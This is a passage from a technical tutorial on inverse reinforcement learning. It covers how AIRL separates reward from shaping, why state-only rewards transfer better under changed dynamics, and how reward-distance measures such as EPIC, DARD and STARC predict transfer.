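|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.64 |

The gain from adding comparisons fits the argument for combining sources, although the test did not examine which rewards the data left undetermined. In one real-robot experiment, training with Robometer's scores raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with scores from *RoboReward* (2026), another model that scores video, raised it to 55%. *TOPReward* (2026) needs no training on robot tasks. It prompts an existing video-language model to judge whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

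Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TaRL* that a video may not show whether a robot's grip is firm or which way its fingers are pushing. They learned a reward from touch sensors on the robot's fingers and added it to a basic task reward. The success rate rose from 34% to 56% for threading a nut in simulation, and from 37% to 97% for picking up a cube on a real robot.

Even this reward does not measure effort, because Wu and colleagues divide each touch recording by its largest value to make the reward work across objects. This removes the absolute amount of force, so a robot that squeezes twice as hard as necessary could get the same score.

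Video also doesn't show the clearest evidence of an action cost, which is that the demonstrator chooses one action more often than another with the same effect, as with the stiff and easy buttons in the earlier example. Most progress models would not learn such a cost anyway, because they are trained on labels of how complete the task is, not on the demonstrator's choices.

For a robot learning from human video, this loss may be smaller than it looks. Fatigue in a person's arm is a poor guide to wear in a motor, so the person's action penalties would probably be wrong for the robot even if they could be inferred from the video. The robot's own penalties have to come from another source, such as measurements of motor current.

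## Building a reward model with a separate shaping term

Most of the calculations so far assumed a short list of states and known dynamics. An engineer working on a robot usually has neither, and has to train a neural network on recorded behaviour. The network's output may combine the reward for a step with the value of what comes after it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to separate the two by learning one function, g, for the reward and another, h, for the shaping. This works in deterministic environments if g depends only on the state, but the separation fails if g also takes the action as an input.

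### How the training works

AIRL trains two models against each other. A policy π acts in the environment, and a classifier called the discriminator tries to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. For each state and action, the discriminator estimates the probability that they came from the expert:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

The policy supplies π(a|s), so f is the only part that the discriminator has to learn. Training repeats four steps:

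1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D is high on the expert's data and low on the policy's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The −log π term acts as an entropy bonus with λ = 1, so the policy moves towards the soft-optimal policy for f. Fu and colleagues show that when the policy reaches that optimum, the update to f is the same as in maximum causal entropy IRL. An earlier proposal used the same discriminator on whole trajectories, but its estimates varied too much to be useful, so Fu and colleagues applied it to single steps.

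Suppose that in the three-state environment the policy starts by picking actions a and b equally often, while the expert picks action a 86% of the time. The best discriminator gives D = 0.86/(0.86 + 0.50) = 0.63 for a and 0.22 for b. The policy then receives a reward of 0.54 for a and −1.26 for b, so it learns to pick action a more often.

Training converges when the policy behaves like the expert. The two are then indistinguishable, so D is ½ everywhere. This requires exp(f) = π, so f(s,a) = log π(a|s), which is the expert's advantage function. It is the myopic reward from earlier, which fails after the destinations swap.

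Early in training, f does reward being in A, because the expert visits A more often than the untrained policy does. It starts at 0.54 in A and −1.26 in B. Both values fade to zero as the policy comes to match the expert, so f contains less and less information about which destination the expert prefers.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

To avoid ending up with the advantage, Fu and colleagues give f a fixed structure:

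f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. They give the model somewhere to put the value of future states, so that g doesn't have to hold it. Theorem C.1 in their paper states that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, and h equals the expert's value function up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, and that training reaches the optimal f. The proof is short:

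1. At the optimum, f equals the advantage, which in a deterministic environment is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).
2. Let e = h − V be the error in h. Setting the two expressions for f equal gives γe(s') = e(s) − (g(s) − r(s)).
3. The right side depends only on s, so e must be the same at every state that can follow s. Decomposability extends this to all states, so e is some constant k.
4. Substituting k back in gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k.

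In the three-state environment, g(S) = 0, g(A) = 1 and g(B) = −1 fit exactly, with h equal to the soft values 5.54, 5.99 and 3.99. But the environment isn't decomposable, so the alternative reward of 2, −1.22 and −3.22 also fits, with a different h. Separating h therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that a state-only reward already had.

For transfer, the engineer keeps g and discards h, which approximates the expert's value function in the training environment. Keeping h would not change which policy is optimal, whatever the dynamics, as long as the discount is the same, but it can slow down learning. In a maze, for example, h rises along the expert's route, so if that route is later blocked, h would keep drawing a new agent towards the obstruction.

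The full discriminator reward, f − log π, is a worse choice for transfer than g. An earlier version of *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a procedure that transfers it. If π is still the old policy, this reward is zero on every transition covered in training, because f has converged to log π. The agent would have no reason to prefer A to B even in the original environment.

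### Why g must not take the action as an input

If g can depend on the action, the demonstrations no longer determine how f splits into g and h. As shown earlier, for any choice of value function, some state-action reward fits the demonstrations. In a deterministic environment, h can therefore be any function, and some g will still make f equal to the advantage. For example, if h = 0, that g is the advantage.

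Training still has to settle on one solution. Weight decay, a common default that penalises large parameters, pushes it towards the wrong one because it favours a small h. If g and h are tables and the penalty applies equally to both, the best fit in the three-state example assigns 1.28 of the preference of 1.8 to the action and only 0.52 to its destination. Without h, the action's share was 0.99, so adding h increases the error after the swap.

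A state-only g avoids this because it gives a and b the same value in S. The whole preference has to come from γh(s'), so h(A) − h(B) must be 2. The rewards in A and B must also differ by 2, because f is zero in both.

### Random transitions

When outcomes are random, f contains the value of the state the agent reached instead of the average over possible next states. Fu and colleagues call f a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. The estimate is right on average, but the discriminator has to fit each transition separately.

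In the slippery version of the example, a reaches A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while b always reaches B. The expert now prefers a by 1.44 and picks it 81% of the time. After picking a, the expert and the policy are equally likely to slip to B. The outcome therefore doesn't help the discriminator distinguish them, and the best f has the same value for both outcomes of a. But with the true reward and value function, f is 1.8 higher when a reaches A than when it reaches B.

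If g is state-only, f can't fit this exactly, because f depends only on s and s' and so must give the same value to a slip into B and a deliberate move there. When I solve for the point where neither model can improve, the policy picks action a 72% of the time and g(A) exceeds g(B) by about 1.3, whereas the true difference is 2. More data would not correct this error. The order is still right, so this agent would choose correctly after a swap, but it could choose wrongly when the decision depends on how much better A is.

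If g can depend on the action, an exact fit exists, but it is the wrong one. Giving both outcomes of action a the same f requires h(A) = h(B), so h cannot account for the difference between the destinations, and the whole preference of 1.44 goes into g as a reward for the action. In general, h must be equal at any two states that can follow the same action. If chains of such states connect the whole environment, h is constant and g equals the advantage plus a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls the separation "approximate" when g isn't state-only or the dynamics are random, which seems too mild when both are true.

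One remedy is to replace h(s') with its average over next states, computed with a learned dynamics model. A state-only g can then fit the slippery example exactly, with a gap of 2. If g also depends on the action, the only effect of averaging is that h can again be chosen freely.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues report that the state-action model learned a shaped advantage function in the random 16-state environments described earlier. This follows from the argument above if each action could lead to almost any state, which seems likely when transitions are drawn at random.

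Two further transfer tests used continuous states. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the opening in the wall moved to the other side after training. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and the test version had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is a related method that learns a policy but no reusable reward.

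| | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only g | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action g | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory method, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-trajectory method, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one, but with the state-action reward, the agent took the old, blocked route. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait it had never used in training, but its score was only 41% of that of an ant trained on the true reward.

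The whole-trajectory method failed with both kinds of input. It had also done badly on most tasks when the dynamics didn't change, and removing the action can't fix a method that fits the demonstrations poorly. The AIRL results may also be partly due to g being restricted to a linear function in the continuous tasks, where h was a small neural network. The experiments didn't test whether a more flexible g would transfer as well.

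Leaving out the action had a price when the environment stayed the same. In this comparison, each method saw 50 demonstrations. The table converts the scores to a scale where random behaviour is 0% and the expert is 100%:

| | State-only g | State-action g |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91% | 95% |
| Ant | 73% | 82% |
| Swimmer | 97% | 99% |
| Half-cheetah | 67% | 101% |

The raw half-cheetah scores were 891.9 and 1839.8. The loss was small on two of the four tasks, so its size depends on the task as well as the algorithm.

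### The choice of policy optimiser

Step 4 of the training loop allows any reinforcement learning algorithm, but the choice can affect the learned reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds its own entropy bonus, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh data and, in its standard form, maximises reward alone. SAC imitated the expert faster, but the rewards learned with it transferred poorly in five tests: three changes of maze, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed almost as well as training on the true reward.

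The paper explains this with a theorem. If the expert is strictly optimal but the learner receives an entropy bonus, the learned reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the training dynamics. The extra term appears because only the learner receives the bonus. In the proof by Fu and colleagues, both receive it, and the term cancels.

The reward f − log π already includes an entropy bonus, so SAC adds a second one. Once the policy matches the expert, f − log π is zero everywhere, so it no longer pushes PPO to change the policy. SAC's own bonus still rewards more random actions, which would pull the policy away from the expert. Giving SAC the reward f alone, with an entropy bonus of weight 1, should remove the double counting.

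But entropy may not fully explain the difference. Fu and colleagues list an entropy weight of 1.0 for the maze, where transfer was nearly perfect. PPO also trained for longer than SAC. In an earlier version of *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, PPO trained for 5 million steps in the mazes and 10 million on the ant, while SAC trained for 1.5 million and 3 million. An engineer can reasonably start with PPO, but the experiments don't isolate what makes it better.

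### Learning a state-only reward without a shaping term

f-IRL (Ni et al.) learns a state-only reward without a shaping term. It compares how often the expert and the agent visit each state, and changes the reward until these frequencies match. It doesn't need the expert's actions, and it can also work from a description of how often the agent should visit each state.

The method repeats three steps. It trains a soft-optimal agent on the current reward, estimates the ratio of expert visits to agent visits in each state, and updates the reward's parameters θ. For one common measure of the mismatch between the distributions, the update is proportional to

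cov( Σ ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), Σ ∇r_θ(s) ),

where ρ_E and ρ are the visit frequencies of the expert and the agent, each sum runs over the states in a trajectory, and the covariance is over the agent's trajectories. In words, the reward rises in states that tend to occur on trajectories the expert would favour. If the agent in the three-state example visits A and B equally often, the ratio is 1.72 in A and 0.28 in B. The reward therefore goes up in A and down in B, until the agent visits each as often as the expert does.

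Ni and colleagues tested whether their learned reward could train a new agent from scratch in the original environment. With one expert demonstration, the new agents earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. A simpler maximum entropy method with a state-only reward did about as well, at 79% to 96%. The reward from their SAC-based version of AIRL produced agents that earned −3% of the expert's return on the half-cheetah. AIRL had imitated the expert too poorly on the other three robots for its rewards to be worth testing there.

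On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and the maximum entropy method 145.5. The scores given for AIRL and the true reward, 130.3 and 315.5, are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, so they probably come from the older experiment. The three state-only methods score similarly, so restricting the inputs seems to matter more than including a separate shaping term h. All three score less than half as much as the true reward.

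### Admitting actions while hiding where they lead

A state-only reward can't include action costs. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tried to keep actions in the reward without letting it absorb the dynamics. A state-action reward can contain shaping only if it predicts the next state in some form, so their method, DARL, makes that prediction difficult.

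DARL converts the state and the action separately into features. Another network is trained to predict the next state from these features, and training penalises features that make this prediction possible. The discriminator takes only the features as input. A setting η controls the strength of the penalty.

DARL also deals with forgetting. A discriminator trains against a policy that keeps improving, so by the end the discriminator may no longer detect bad behaviour. When Luo and colleagues trained GAIL on the half-cheetah, the final discriminator gave poor behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour. DARL saves a discriminator every 5 iterations and averages the rewards from all of them, about 100 in a full run. Fu and colleagues had used the milder remedy of keeping the policy's data from the previous 20 iterations in the training set.

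To test transfer, Luo and colleagues varied the strength of gravity and trained new policies on each learned reward. They measured *reward consistency*, the share of policy updates for which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction:

| | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
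| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so AIRL's rewards were often useless or misleading here. Part of the difference may come from the averaging, since the other methods used only their final discriminator. But the penalty also mattered. With η = 0, DARL still learned to run in the original half-cheetah environment but learned nothing once gravity changed. Setting η too high also hurt performance, because the features lost information needed for the reward.

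The three-state example suggests a limit to this approach. In S, any feature that distinguishes a from b also predicts the next state, so the penalty discourages keeping the distinction, whether it reflects absorbed value or real effort. DARL can more easily keep a preference between two buttons that both lead to A. A change in gravity doesn't test this limit, and Luo and colleagues didn't report whether their rewards had recovered the true action costs.

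More recent work has returned to state-based rewards, using features learned from several environments. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains one set of features to recognise the dynamics and another to recognise the goal. TraIRL, an earlier method by Gui and Doshi (2025), learns a single set of features shared across environments. When only the dynamics changed, both methods reached 96% to 98% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. When the dynamics and goal were each familiar but had not been paired before, ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% and TraIRL 50% to 57%.

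These figures depend on giving the methods data from the target environment, by default 20% of the states from one expert demonstration. Without those states, ConTraIRL's return on new half-cheetah pairings fell from 95% to 4%, and the other methods did no better. ConTraIRL also needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. Its reward takes the dynamics label as an input, so it is closer to a family of rewards than to one reward that works everywhere.

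Gui and colleagues also trained small classifiers on their features to check what the features contained. From the goal features, classifiers predicted the goal with 97.1% accuracy. They also predicted the dynamics with 34.5% accuracy, against 20% for guessing, so some information about the dynamics had leaked into the goal features. The same check works on the inner layers of any reward network if the training data come from more than one environment.

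### Settings and warning signs

Software defaults make the choice of inputs easy to overlook. In `imitation`, an open-source Python library that includes AIRL, the basic reward network has separate options for the current state, the action, the next state and the end of an episode. It uses the state and the action by default, so a user who wants a state-only reward has to set `use_action=False`.

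A reward that doesn't take the action as an input can still depend on it if the observation reveals it. Some robots include their last command in the observation, and a stack of recent video frames can show which way the agent has just moved. Using the next state as an input instead of the action gives a pair reward R(s,s'), which can absorb all of the shaping and make h redundant. This is harmless only under the conditions given earlier for pair rewards.

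Three other settings affect whether the shaping cancels or stays out of g:

- The discount in γh(s') − h(s) has to match the agent's discount.
- When an episode ends, h has to count as zero in the final state. Otherwise the agent may gain or lose reward by ending early.
- Weight decay on h should be weak, particularly if g can depend on the action.

During training, it helps to log more than the policy's score, because a policy can imitate the expert perfectly while g is wrong. These checks need only the training environment:

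| What to log | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator accuracy on fresh data | Stays well above 50% | f hasn't converged, or can't fit random outcomes |
| Sum of exp(g(s,a)) over actions | Nearly the same in every state | g is the advantage |
| Range of h across states | Nearly flat, though some states are clearly better for the expert | g contains the value of future states |
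| g from several training runs, minus its average | Differs between runs | The demonstrations don't determine g |
| g on data from early, bad policies | Higher than on expert data | The model has forgotten what bad behaviour looks like |
| Return of a new agent trained on the frozen g | Far below the expert's | g worked only alongside the policy it trained with |

The sum in the second row works as a check because the advantage is log π, so its exponentials are the action probabilities, which add up to 1 in each state. In the three-state example, the sum is 1 in every state for the advantage, but for the true reward it is 2 in S, 2.72 in A and 0.37 in B. The check applies only if g depends on the action and there are few enough actions to list.

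If g shows these signs and the demonstrator probably cares about actions, changing the network is unlikely to be enough. Demonstrations under several chosen dynamics, as in the method of Villin and colleagues, provide information that demonstrations from a single environment lack.

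## Testing the chosen form under changed dynamics

The rank checks show which faults a learned reward can have, but they assume known dynamics and a demonstrator who behaves as modelled. With a neural network and a real demonstrator, an engineer also has to test the reward. The test has to change the dynamics, because the faulty rewards in the worked examples all fit their training data perfectly.

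### The test procedure

1. Fit every candidate form to the same demonstrations, using several random seeds. Also train a policy that simply copies the demonstrator, as a baseline.
2. Compare how well the forms predict held-out demonstrations from the training environment, and drop any form that does clearly worse.
3. Freeze each reward. Train a new policy on it from scratch, first in the training environment and then in each changed one. If the true reward is known, train policies on that too.
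4. Score the new policies by the true reward, or compare their predictions with fresh demonstrations from the changed environments.
5. For each form, report the largest loss over the whole set of environments.

Step 2 can rule out a form but can't show that one will transfer. In the three-state example, the true reward and the shaped and myopic state-action rewards all have an average log-likelihood of −0.41 per choice in S, on both training and held-out data. Held-out demonstrations guard against overfitting, but they come from the same dynamics, so rewards that differ by an undetectable change get the same score.

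Step 3 trains a new policy from scratch because a reward may work only for the policy that trained with it. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) ran AIRL in the maze from the original AIRL experiments. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.43 with a state-only reward and −5.05 with a state-action reward, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained in the same maze on the same rewards, now frozen, scored −27.3 with the state-only reward and −30.7 with the state-action reward. A state-only reward had transferred well in the original experiment, where g was linear. Gleave and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, which may explain part of the difference, though their software also differed.

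McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures in rewards learned from preferences. Their severity could depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in its training data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal policies after retraining with new seeds in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the reward learning had used. It therefore makes sense to score policies at several training lengths.

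Policies trained on the true reward help distinguish a bad learned reward from a bad optimiser. If they also fail in a changed environment, the result there is weak evidence about the learned reward.

When nobody knows the true reward, a few fresh demonstrations under the new dynamics can be enough to test the chosen form. In the earlier example with a tiring action, the demonstrator picks action a 19% of the time after the swap, but the state-only reward predicts 63%. Ten fresh choices would typically favour the correct prediction by odds of about 60 to 1. The test only works if the demonstrator has had time to adapt to the change.

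The largest loss, which Villin and colleagues also use, is a better measure than the average. If the loss is zero in nine environments and 9.47 in the tenth, the average is only 0.95, even though the agent does as badly as possible in the tenth. Dividing each environment's loss by the gap between its best and worst possible returns makes losses comparable across environments. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. With 20 environments and a standard error of 0.5 in each, it would be about 0.9 even if every true loss were zero. Rerunning the worst environment with new seeds corrects for this.

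### Choosing changes that expose each fault

Some changes to the dynamics are uninformative tests. When Villin and colleagues used a set of dynamics that all left the same part of the reward undetermined, every method, including copying the demonstrator, did about equally well. The rank check for transfer identifies such changes in advance. Making one change at a time also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure.

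Swapping the effects of actions reveals value that a state-action reward has absorbed from the next state. In the three-state example, the shaped reward loses 9.47 after the swap. The swap doesn't reveal leftover shaping in a state-only reward. For example, the alternative with a reward of 2 in S still contains shaping but loses nothing.

**New self-loops** have the opposite effect. If b keeps the agent in S, optimizing that state-only alternative loses 4.74, while optimizing the shaped state-action reward still leads the agent to pick a and loses nothing. A test with only one of these changes would miss one of the two faulty rewards.

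**Altered outcome probabilities** expose S'-redistribution. It is best to keep the same possible outcomes, because a failure on a transition not seen in training could instead come from a reward value that the model had to guess. Testing one new probability may not be enough. In the earlier example, the learned reward of 2 for A and −4 for B still led to the right choice when a's chance of reaching A fell from 80% to 20%. At 60%, the true average for a is 0.6, which beats the certain 0.5 from b, but the learned average is −0.4, so the agent picks b.

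Making moves less reliable also tests the reward in states that a good policy normally avoids. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid that lead to the same route when every move succeeds. Under one of them, a cell beside the route carries a penalty of 4. If the agent can slip, then under that reward it should accept a penalty of 1 to avoid the cell, so the two rewards lead to different routes.

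**An easier route to a known state** exposes hidden action penalties. The demonstrator in the earlier example finds action a tiring and likes state A slightly better than state B. If an effortless third action also leads to A, the demonstrator picks it 50% of the time, but the inferred state-only reward predicts 27%. An agent that optimises this reward keeps going to B and earns 2.37 less than the best possible return of 9.47. A state-action reward has no value for an action absent from the demonstrations, so a test of both forms can use the original two actions and make b lead to A instead of B. The demonstrator then picks b 73% of the time, while any state-only reward predicts an even split.

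### Reading the results

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The state-only form predicts held-out choices clearly worse | The demonstrator cares about actions, or the state lacks a variable | Add the action, or record effort or fuel in the state |
| The policy trained alongside the reward does well, but a new one fails in the same environment | The reward is accurate only on transitions that the first policy took | Keep data from early policies, average saved rewards, or change the training algorithm |
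| The agent repeats the old action after the swap | A state-action reward has absorbed the value of the next state | Collect demonstrations under other dynamics, or use R(s) or R(s,s') if actions don't matter |
| The agent stays in a new loop that the demonstrator would leave | Leftover shaping in a state-only reward | Show the demonstrator choosing whether to wait, or fix enough known reward values |
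| R(s,a,s') fails when only probabilities change, and training runs disagree about single outcomes | S'-redistribution | Use R(s,s') if its rank check passes, or compare trajectories with different outcomes |
| The agent ignores an easier route to a state the demonstrator likes | A state-only reward has treated an action cost as a dislike of the destination | Add the action and collect demonstrations under other dynamics |
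| Performance falls as retraining gets longer | The new policy has found transitions with wrong rewards | Add data on those transitions, or limit training |
| Policies trained on the true reward fail too | The optimiser | Fix the optimiser before judging any reward |

A state-action reward can also fail when outcome probabilities change. If training runs agree on the average reward but disagree on the rewards for individual outcomes, this suggests that reward has been redistributed among those outcomes.

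### Comparing rewards directly with EPIC

In a benchmark or simulator, someone usually knows the true reward and can measure how far a learned reward is from it without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because shaping can change every value harmlessly. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore both shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward with

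C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where the expectation draws S, A and S' independently from chosen distributions of states and actions. Shaping raises the reward for a transition into s' by γΦ(s'), but lowers the average reward for leaving s' by Φ(s'), so the first two terms cancel its effect. The third term does the same for s, and the last removes constants. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and reports

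√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For a state-only reward, C equals γ times the reward in the next state, minus a constant. We can therefore compare two state-only rewards just by correlating their values. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same simplification for rewards that depend only on the next state.

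The result depends on which transitions the coverage distribution includes. In the three-state example, the true reward becomes 0.9 for arriving in A and −0.9 for arriving in B. The shaped state-action reward stays at 0.9 for a and −0.9 for b. The distance between them is then:

| Transitions compared | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Original environment only | 0 |
| Original and swapped environments equally | 0.71 |
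| Swapped environment only | 1 |

EPIC with narrow coverage has the same weakness as held-out demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance bounds the loss under any dynamics if the coverage includes the transitions that the optimal policies take, but the bound is loose. In the three-state example with uniform coverage, the distance would have to be below about 0.004 to guarantee anything.

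### Bringing in the dynamics

Because EPIC covers transitions broadly, it has to evaluate the learned reward on some that may be impossible, such as a robot jumping across a room. A neural network's output on these is close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). DARD draws next states from a model of the environment instead of from all states, so it mostly compares a transition with others nearby.

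DARD relies on the dynamics staying similar after training, which is a serious limitation in a transfer test. Wulfe and colleagues included a reward that was correct on possible transitions and random on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was zero under DARD, and 0.53 under EPIC in a simulated robot arm. Zero is the right result if those transitions remain impossible, but the EPIC distance is a useful warning if they might become possible. DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as they often do for robots with short time steps.

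Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove S'-redistribution, which EPIC and DARD leave in. One version of their distance replaces the reward with

E[R(s,a,S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

where V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. This is the advantage of each action under that policy. The method then rescales both rewards and measures the distance between them. A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss in that environment, relative to the range of possible returns. EPIC has no such lower limit, since two rewards can be far apart and still lead to equally good policies.

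For transfer, Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance between rewards using the dynamics of the environment where the learned reward will be used. In the three-state example, the distance between the shaped state-action reward and the true reward is zero before the swap and the largest possible after it. This means calculating the distance separately for each new environment, which fits the test procedure well.

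Sampling can distort estimates of the distance between rewards in continuous environments. In a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the correct distance was zero. They estimated 1.71 for the opposite reward, and their ranking of the five rewards they compared was still sensible. Including a shaped copy of the reference reward in the comparison shows how much of a measured distance is noise.

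### When most transitions are missing

A log of real behaviour usually contains only a small share of all conceivable transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how this affects EPIC's conversion step. In an eight-state example, they applied random shaping to the same reward 1,000 times and each time converted the reward for one transition. The converted reward was always the same when every transition was sampled, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, so the conversion left much of the shaping in place.

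The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes averages over the next states that actually follow in the data. These averages alone would leave some shaping, so SRRD adds four more average rewards, chosen so that the leftover potentials cancel. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the remaining error, as a fraction of the converted reward's possible size, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that missing transitions are rare among those that follow the environment's normal dynamics.

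Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether SRRD could identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar labelled rewards. It was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. These experiments measured similarity, not returns under new dynamics. SRRD makes better use of the logged transitions, but it provides no evidence about transitions that only the new environment allows.

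### How well distances predicted transfer

The most direct evidence comes from the maze experiment in which Gleave and colleagues moved the wall and trained new policies on each reward. The coverage came from random behaviour, expert behaviour or a mixture of the two.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.59 |
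| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

EPIC separated the good learned rewards from the poor ones, and it placed the state-only AIRL reward closer to the true reward than the state-action one. But both AIRL rewards were poor, so the experiment only weakly supports choosing the state-only form. Gleave and colleagues designed the mirage reward to be correct except near a false goal behind the wall. Random and expert behaviour rarely reached that area, so only the mixture of the two revealed the fault.

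Other results concern unchanged dynamics. In the robot arm, a reward learned by regression led to a return of 82.3, and one learned from preferences led to 32.8. With random coverage, EPIC wrongly put the preference reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182. DARD correctly put the regression reward closer, at 0.050 against 0.064. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with loss of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, which rose to 0.873 when size was measured differently.

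Distances are therefore useful for screening many rewards before the slower test of training policies. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while Gleave and colleagues estimated that training the policies would take about four hours. The final decision should still be based on policies trained in the changed environments.

### What a finite test leaves open

A learned reward can pass a transfer test by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward that closely matched the true one on its training transitions in a small grid world. Adding a second goal badly distorted a learned reward's output, but the resulting policy was still good. In another case, the learned reward would have led the agent towards an object that destroyed the goal.

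Random testing can only support a statistical claim about how often a reward fails. If a reward passes in all 300 randomly drawn environments, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of environments from the same distribution. This bound doesn't apply to environments from a different distribution, and a rare failure may still be severe.

Without further assumptions about the reward, passing any finite number of tests cannot prove that it transfers to all dynamics. Each test covers only the transitions that the policies visit, and an untested environment may depend on a part of the reward that no tested environment involves. The discount needs testing too if it will change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, when actions affect what happens next, even a tiny change in the discount can put two rewards that fit the same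 demonstrations at the largest possible STARC distance from each other.
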